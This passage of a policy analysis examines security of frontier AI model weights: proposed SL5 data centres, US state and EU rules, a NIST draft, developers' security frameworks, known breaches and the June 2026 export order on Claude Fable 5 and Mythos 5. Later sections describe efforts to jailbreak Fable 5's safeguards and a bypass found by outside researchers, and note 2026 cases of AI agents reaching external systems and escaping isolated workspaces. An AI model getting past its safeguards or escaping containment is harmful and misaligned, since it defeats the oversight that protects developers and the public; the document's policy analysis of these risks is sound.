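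Nevo proposes building the facilities in stages, starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. The pilot sites could host government work and, in an emergency, house models found to be dangerous only after training. The last stage is full-scale SL5 data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The first stages look much less speculative than the last, because the pilot sites resemble the secure centres that RAND said in August 2026 were feasible with proven technology.

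MATS, a research training programme, says Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. The team could use a prototype to investigate questions that experts have so far settled by judgement, such as how much slower researchers work behind an enclave boundary.

### Paying for security before anyone needs it

Nobody has published a full cost estimate for the draft's requirements. The best available guide is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars, although it covers government-owned facilities. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, puts the planned investment of American data-centre operators at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The industry as a whole could probably afford the buildings if the cost were spread over several years.

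Lost productivity may be a bigger objection. Researchers would give up interactive coding near the weights, which would make it even harder to study how models work internally. They would work in windowless rooms without phones and wait for reviewers to sign their code. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that a team that suspects a break-in has to decide whether shutting down a cluster is worth the lost computing time, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data.

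Preparing early avoids most of these costs until a developer activates SL5. IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build in at the outset, and sometimes impossible to add later. This argument is convincing for shielding, site layout and chip design, but weaker for equipment a developer could buy in a few months or rules that may change before anyone uses them. Companies are building data centres now, and any they finish without built-in security features may need an expensive retrofit.

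To get much benefit from SL5, even a well-prepared developer would have to activate it before training the model it wanted to protect, based on a forecast of what that model would be able to do. If the developer waited until a finished model proved dangerous, the weights would spend up to six more months under weaker protection, and moving them to an enclave would not recover a copy stolen in the meantime. Open-weight models might also have caught up by then, since Epoch AI estimates that they match the best closed models about four months after those are released.

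## Security duties in law, procurement and company policy

No American law requires a developer to reach any of RAND's security levels or to prepare for SL5. Existing security duties come from defence procurement, three state legislatures and the European Union. Most require a developer to describe how it protects its weights and then follow that description, so the developer largely decides how strong the protection is.

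| Instrument | Who is covered | Duty concerning weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorization act for 2026 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Follow a security framework, once the Pentagon has put it into its contract rules | The Pentagon, by a method it has yet to settle |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state attorney general |
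| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus registration | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A similar framework, plus a yearly audit | A private auditor and the attorney general |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office |

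### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Section 1513, which Congress enacted in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section covers weights, source code, training data and methods. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft.

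For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the networks the government uses for intelligence and military command. This is the closest American law comes to RAND's upper levels, because the requirements start from the attacker a system is likely to attract. But the Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development, which gives contractors an argument against every expensive requirement.

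Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. After that date, Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* still treated the framework's content as an open question, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework since. Until it does and changes its contract rules, section 1513 binds the department but places no new duties on developers. A companion provision required the Pentagon to write a security policy for its own AI systems within 180 days and report on threats and defences by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

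Even a finished framework would apply only to systems the Pentagon acquires. A developer's most valuable weights may belong to a research model it has not sold, which the framework would not cover. The framework might also miss developers in dispute with the Pentagon. The agreements the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May 2026 did not include Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the department over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

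That bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026, would require large suppliers to report on their security. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the maker of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. They would have to:

- describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights
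- submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days
- report known or suspected thefts, sabotage and espionage affecting their models
- notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national security risk

The bill would let officials learn much more about the suppliers' security, but it would not set a minimum standard. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* contains a related proposal for a Pentagon programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

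Civilian agencies have a narrower rule. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has had a contract clause for language models. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause protects the data agencies put into a model or get out of it, and that contractors must pass some of its duties on to subcontractors. A developer could handle this data properly without storing its model weights securely.

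### Who checks a defence contractor

In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which governs how suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. On 13 July 2026, less than seven months after the section became law, the Pentagon suspended the CMMC phase that would have required suppliers handling such information to have an outside assessor's approval to win contracts from 10 November.

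Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* reports that suppliers must still follow 110 controls from a NIST publication, score themselves and have a senior official confirm compliance each year. The government can also conduct its own evaluations. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted the programme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time.

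Small companies had good reason to complain. One with five employees was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay for it and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The same sum would be 0.04 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. Securing a frontier developer would cost far more, but the case for exempting small machine shops does not apply to it. The Pentagon could keep outside assessments for AI developers even if it drops them for most other suppliers.

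Self-assessment carries some legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that certifies its security falsely, or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe triple damages, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million in November 2026. The Justice Department alleged missing security plans, missing controls and inaccurate scores, but no particular breach, so it did not need to wait for a theft. But the settlement came almost nine years after the alleged failures began, a delay that would give a thief plenty of time to use a stolen model.

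### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The term most naturally includes the private weights of a model that the public uses through a chatbot. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes New York's similar rule more narrowly, as covering models not yet launched. On that reading, the duty would end when the model goes on sale.

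A developer must keep any specific promise it publishes. If its framework says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and someone makes a copy without both approvals, the developer has broken the law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to promise only "appropriate access controls". The developer may also redact details to protect its security, so outsiders may see little more than headings, but it must retain the full text for five years.

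Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to set minimum safety measures and update them. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted California's law with the New York bill at the time, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The duties listed in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* are now close to California's. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers several subjects, including the security of model weights. ARI's objection to SB 53 therefore seems to apply to much of the New York law as well.

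California's incident rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied an entire frontier model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it under that clause. For export control, the theft itself is the harm, and officials who learned of it could still warn other developers or look for the thief.

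New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe it has. The state also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust to supervise them. A new state research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Reviewers comparing several frameworks could at least notice when one company leaves out a protection that the others describe. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

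Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Wilson Sonsini place the framework duty in the same later stage. The enrolled bill, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), also sets rules for auditors' access and the publication of results. The auditor will compare a company's conduct with the law and the company's own framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily. Even so, the audit will be the first outside check that American law requires for developers that do not sell to the government.

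Congress could still override state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill.

### The European code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe. The Commission has been able to impose fines for violations since August 2026.

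Under the security chapter, a signatory first states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. It then adopts measures to stop them, such as a register of every copy of the weights, encryption in storage and transit, restricted interfaces and independent security reviews. It can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. This resembles RAND's method, except that the developer chooses its own level above the minimum. A closed model is exempt if it is no more capable than one anybody can download, as in the Diffusion Rule.

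Unlike California's law, the code requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which weights leave its control, within five days, even if no one is injured. The Commission might therefore learn of the theft of an American model before any American state does.

### NIST's comparison with supercomputing centres

The laws allow for a technical standard, and NIST has started to prepare one for AI data centres. NIST had already analysed the threats to older centres for high-performance computing, where scientists run simulations, and published security controls for them. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is a gap analysis that identifies what changes when a similar building trains and runs AI models, so that NIST can later adapt those controls.

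Both kinds of centre have four zones, with different problems in each.

| Zone | What changes in an AI data centre | The new danger |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A gateway takes requests from outside users and applications, and data moves in and out. | Malicious prompts, and copying of a model through its answers |
| Management | There are more users, more shared data and more legal duties. | An intrusion is harder to notice in the volume of activity. |
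| Computing | AI chips are densely packed, and several customers may share them. | Data left in a chip's memory can reach the next customer. |
| Storage | Valuable models sit beside huge datasets, some from outside. | Theft, or data planted to corrupt a model |

Some security risks lie below the operating system. Server boards have a separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine or change its firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over this processor can bypass security programs on the main computer and may keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. A developer that monitors only its operating systems could miss such an attacker, even if it has strict rules about which employees may open a weight file.

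Customers, model owners and data-centre operators also have reasons to distrust one another. A bank that uses a model in a rented data centre wants to keep its questions private. The developer wants to hide the model's weights from the operator. The operator worries that a customer's code will attack the data centre's other systems. The draft calls this a three-way "trust dilemma".

Guo and Tomlinson make six groups of recommendations:

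- Guard the gateway: check prompts before they reach the model, and log requests and answers.
- Monitor who uses data and models, and keep records that an auditor can examine.
- Use "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time, together with confidential computing and hardware that verifies software before it runs.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
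- Design training so that it can continue when equipment fails.
- Build in security and the means of verifying it from the start.

Confidential computing, which is meant to hide data from the operator, could conflict with the gateway, which is supposed to record users' questions and the model's answers. If the operator keeps those records, the bank's questions are no longer private. If only the model's developer can read the records, the operator has to rely on the developer to report suspicious activity. A final standard would need to specify who keeps which records.

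The draft is also much less specific than the work of RAND or the SL5 Task Force. It has no security levels, and it mentions limits on data leaving high-security centres without suggesting a figure. It covers only the computing environment. NIST is leaving buildings, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related project, although the draft names insiders and compromised parts as threats. Basing the draft on supercomputing centres saves work, but those centres rarely serve the public, so they are least useful as a model for the gateway, where AI data centres differ most from them.

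NIST's draft guidelines are voluntary for companies, and comments on them closed on 25 September 2026. Tomlinson's employer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the successor to the US AI Safety Institute), is writing them with NIST's computer security staff. A final version could still gain legal weight, because Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the draft, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards. According to the draft, AI data-centre security currently lacks established standards.

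### What the developers have promised

The state laws make a company's own framework enforceable, so its exact wording matters. The policies five American developers published in 2025 differed widely in how clearly they named an attacker.

| Developer | Policy | Commitment on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025 | Protect against most attackers who do not work for a state, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers |
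| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommended levels from RAND's scale, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Security controls before release at "High" capability, and already during development at "Critical" |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Restrict dangerous models to a small group and protect them from hacking and theft |
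| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind's version was the easiest for an outsider to interpret, because RAND has described what each level should stop. But it was a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company said its value depended on other developers doing the same. Anthropic's was more definite about what it excluded. Despite the similar names, RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, while Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 standard shortly before activating it. OpenAI listed types of control without tying them to RAND's scale. Meta's commitment mattered only for models whose weights it decided not to publish, since it had released the weights of many others.

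Companies can revise these policies, and under SB 53 a large developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A regulator can enforce only the version in effect at the time.

Independent assessors have had to rely mainly on documents. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded companies' overall safety practices, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades combine many subjects and draw on published material and companies' answers to a survey. The graders did not test the companies' defences by trying to steal a model, so a developer with excellent but secret defences could score worse than one with average defences and a detailed policy.

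### Known breaches and the response to them

The best-known losses were technically simple. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly for download. The same year a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and read employees' discussions of its technology. The company told its staff but not the public or the police, and the breach became public only in 2024.

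A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He avoided immediate detection by pasting text into a notes program on his work laptop and saving it as PDF files. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Only the LLaMA case involved weights. RAND's rule against copies outside the company's control addresses such leaks. The other two cases support RAND's later concern with research ideas. Nobody was injured in the LLaMA leak, so even a similar leak of a frontier model's weights today would not be a critical safety incident under California's clause on theft.

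In 2026 developers' own AI agents also reached external computer systems. Defences against thieves do not fully address this, because an agent may already have legitimate access to the machines it misuses. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's "insiders" and describe isolated workspaces for running their code, but warn that malicious code can sometimes escape. Limits on outgoing connections would also help, because they restrict a program whatever its purpose.

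California's definition would miss many such cases too. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer in this way would probably not qualify.

Congress's response so far has been mainly organisational. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will assess the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

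### Security as a condition of an export licence

Export licences could give the government more leverage than disclosure laws do, because a company that needs chips has a reason to accept conditions. The Diffusion Rule would have used this leverage on foreign data centres. Darren Guccione, chief executive of the software company Keeper Security, proposes a broader version in *Building Cybersecurity into the Foundation of AI Export Controls*. He wants officials to require a mature security programme before allowing exports of restricted technology. Operators would continuously verify who was using the hardware, keep access logs and undergo annual audits.

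His company sells software for managing passwords and administrators' access, one of the products he wants auditors to look for. He cites research in which more than 53 per cent of organisations reported better protection of sensitive data after adopting such tools and zero trust. The research recorded the organisations' own impressions and did not count prevented thefts. His argument does not depend on his product, though, because a barred customer could use a stolen administrator's account to run a chip without moving the chip.

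Guccione suggests using existing schemes such as ISO 27001, the SOC 2 audit and FedRAMP, which the US government uses for cloud services. These are practical because auditors already know them, but they certify general security management or controls for ordinary data. A company could pass all three without limiting how fast model weights can leave its network, and officials would not know from the results whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

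There is no obvious body to certify compliance. BIS has few inspectors, and its H200 rule set no minimum standard for a buyer's physical security. NIST writes guidance but does not license data centres. Private auditors could certify compliance, but the company under audit would normally choose and pay them. Officials could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors or by re-inspecting a random sample of the sites that passed.

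Cost need not rule the idea out for large sites. Holland & Knight cite compliance costs approaching $600,000 for each small defence supplier. In China in late 2025, an H200 with its share of a server cost roughly $37,000. At that price, 758 chips cost about $28 million, and $600,000 would add around 2 per cent. An AI data centre would be more expensive to assess than a machine shop, but its operator could spread the cost over several years. A university that wants 20 chips could pay more for compliance than for the hardware, so a rule would need a size threshold.

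Enforcement abroad would also be weaker than in American defence contracting. A data centre operator in Jakarta that does not bill the US government faces little risk of liability under the False Claims Act, and BIS could do little more than refuse it further chips.

Like the Diffusion Rule's conditions, a condition on chip exports would not cover data centres in the United States. BIS could try to cover them by requiring a developer to secure its own copies of the weights before sending any abroad. However, BIS would have to attach that condition to a licence requirement, and it has had no general one for closed weights since 4E091 ended.

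## The June 2026 order on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While 4E091 was in the regulations but unenforced, the Commerce Department imposed a more direct control. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though users never received a copy of the weights. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

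### From release to shutdown in three days

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure against hackers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two successors, which its launch post described as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against hacking, while the Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without them. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screened for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the company said happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

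Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking would have had Mythos 5's abilities. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, without finding one, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

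Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and American officials heard about it. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, including deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in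 that time, so it disabled both models worldwide and left its older ones running.

### How dangerous the bypass was

The two sides gave incompatible accounts of what the Amazon researchers had found. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only minor findings. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

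Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

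The government had a better argument in the risk of future jailbreaks. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, and the British testers' progress suggested that this could happen soon. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That is a reason for a temporary ban even if the first bypass did little harm, but not a good reason to ban only foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

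Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless programming requests as a result. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary had found the safeguards inadequate. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the department's technical staff thought highly of them.

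Some observers suspected that officials also wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out this developer. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves the suspicion, but a published standard would have made it easier to dismiss.

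### Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. The letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American institutions qualified. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

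Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models, because Anthropic could already identify the Mythos 5 partners.

On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported that, according to Lutnick's letter, the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic's commitments included looking for security risks and addressing them proactively. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, in line with the voluntary review process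 in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June.

### The two provisions in the letter

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. It was an "is informed" letter that cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a company to obtain a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

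The first provision is much narrower than the order. The order required a licence for a Canadian programmer as well as a Chinese military hacker, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence use concerned the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country. Widening the ban to all foreigners would have achieved little without a way to check identities. The government could argue that the wider ban was needed because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, but the same officer could also claim to be American.

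The dispute over the second provision is about procedure. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. They posed twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Both provisions also apply only if the models are items that the EAR cover. Under the Act, technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by creating a specific entry for weights.

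### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Suppose a French citizen in Boston asks Fable 5 to correct a program. The model runs in a data centre and sends its answer to her screen. This is a deemed export only if Anthropic has released technology or source code to her, and she has not seen the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call this a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily do that, and "theoretical or potential access" does not count. The woman in Boston lacks even potential access to the weights, barring a breach of Anthropic's servers.

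The treatment of cloud services supports the same conclusion. BIS advisory opinions that placed remote use outside the EAR were still on the agency's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years, according to Mayer Brown.

The third comparison is with compiled programs, or object code. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. A foreign person in the United States can therefore receive a complete, working compiled program without a deemed export, and that is much more than someone gets by receiving only a model's answers.

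The object code exclusion does not help a user in Paris, because sending a program abroad is an export whether or not it is compiled. For users abroad, the letter relied on "sending or taking" the model out of the country, but the model stays where it is when it answers a question from Paris. The government would have had a much easier case if Anthropic had put a copy of the weights in a French data centre.

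### The government's strongest arguments

The government could argue that a model's answers can transfer some of its capabilities to a rival, which can use them to train its own model through distillation. Anthropic would have had difficulty denying this risk, because it had warned about distillation attempts by Chinese developers and had built a classifier to counter them.

*Harvard Law Review* answers that BIS does not treat a program as released just because someone might laboriously reconstruct its source from the object code. The comparison is imperfect because reconstructing source code reveals how one program works, while distillation can transfer the general abilities that the government wants to protect. But because distillation requires many answers, the risk of it would support a limit on suspicious mass use much better than a ban on a single question from a foreign student.

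A second argument treats each answer, rather than the model, as the controlled technology, which avoids the problem of release. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so information necessary to develop or use them may be controlled too. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such information, that would clearly be a release.

This is probably the government's best legal theory, but it covers only dangerous answers. A translated recipe, for example, is not necessary for any controlled item. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. The letter also licensed "models" and did not mention particular answers.

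Controlling the weights themselves would have the firmest legal basis, because anyone who receives the weights has received the technology. It would also have the narrowest effect, because the only foreign persons who received them were some of Anthropic's employees. The Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent employees of companies in favoured countries and put no new limits on use through an API. The Trump administration called that rule overreaching, but its own order was stricter on both foreign employees and API use.

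Anthropic could also have appealed to the EAR's exception for published technology and software. *Harvard Law Review* considers this plausible because Fable 5 was so widely available. But the public could only use the model as a service, not download it. And if users never receive the model, which is Anthropic's main defence, it is hard to say that the company has published it to them. Mythos 5 would fit the exception even less well because only selected partners could use it.

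The government might have looked outside export law, to the emergency-powers statute the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud-based services under its sanctions on Russia. But that statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional route, in which BIS would define the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control covering every developer's models. Companies could then at least see what was restricted.

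BIS's November 2026 remote access rule left the question open. The rule licenses the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that using a computer over a network is itself an export.

### Sorting users by nationality

An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship or immigration status. Blocking foreign connections would have stopped a foreign national in Paris but not one in Boston. It would also have stopped Americans travelling abroad, although, if the letter is read literally, they may have needed a licence too.

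To keep the models running for permitted users, Anthropic would have needed several things that it did not have in June 2026:

- **Proof of status.** Each user would have to show a passport, a permanent resident card or evidence of refugee protection, and someone would have to confirm that the document was genuine and belonged to that user. An ordinary driving licence would not do, because foreign residents can get one.
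- **Control of shared accounts.** A company often connects to a model with one digital key that many employees and programs use. It would have to give each person a separate login and stop colleagues from lending theirs.
- **Checks by resellers.** Customers also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and through other companies' applications. Each supplier would have to check its own users, and Anthropic would have to audit the checks or trust them.
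- **Rules for foreign employees.** Anthropic and its customers would have to keep some staff away from the models while their colleagues used them. They would also need to know whether an American engineer could forward an answer to a Canadian colleague, which the letter left unclear.

At Anthropic's scale, this would take a lot of work. If staff spent one minute on each document, checking 100 million users would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Software could do most of the work much faster, but it would still need more than 90 minutes.

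Even a good system for checking nationality would stop honest foreigners more reliably than spies, because a state agency can steal an American's identity or pay an American to open an account. The developer would still have to look for suspicious behaviour after login.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June approved organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to check each worker's nationality. This simpler arrangement made each organisation responsible for its own people. It can work for a hundred banks, utilities and security companies, but it leaves out individual users and small firms unknown to officials.

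Such a system also turns developers into gatekeepers. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments increasingly expect developers to vet users and judge their intentions, though developers' commercial interests may conflict with that role. A developer loses revenue when it turns away a doubtful customer. But after a letter that threatened prosecution, it might turn away too many, starting with those whose documents are hard to check.

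### What nationality checks would cost in privacy

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order. The company already holds sensitive data, because since launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it has kept all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to investigate attacks that span many requests. It says that it logs every time an employee looks at this data, does not use it to train models, and deletes it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

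Someone who stole both sets of data could link a person's passport details to a month of their questions, which might concern an illness, a legal dispute or an unpublished invention. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate company check the passport and report only whether the user qualifies. It could then discard the nationality data, but it would have less evidence to show an official that it had obeyed the order.

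Americans would face difficulties too. Many have no passport, and citizens who wanted to use a model anonymously would have to identify themselves to prove that the order did not apply to them.

### Foreign customers and governments

HSF Kramer warns companies outside the United States that an abrupt change in American policy could cut off tools essential to their business, and advises them to review their contracts and prepare for that possibility. A second American supplier would protect them only partly, since the same kind of letter could stop its service too. Running an open-weight model on their own computers protects them better, because nobody can switch it off remotely.

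The order therefore harmed trade in much the same way that Microsoft's president said the Diffusion Rule had, by making customers doubt that they could count on American technology. Eighteen days without two new models probably did limited direct damage, especially as Anthropic's older models stayed available. But a bank choosing a model to build into its systems for several years will also consider whether access could be cut off again. The best open models are only about four months behind, so the bank may accept a somewhat weaker model in return for control.

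Foreign governments had a more immediate concern about their cyber capabilities. Axios reported that losing the models weakened those of American allies, but did not name or quote any of them. On its face, the order applied even to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The access restored on 26 June went to American organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners, so some foreign defenders had to wait even though the law no longer required a licence.

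### Commerce's defence and the reaction in Congress

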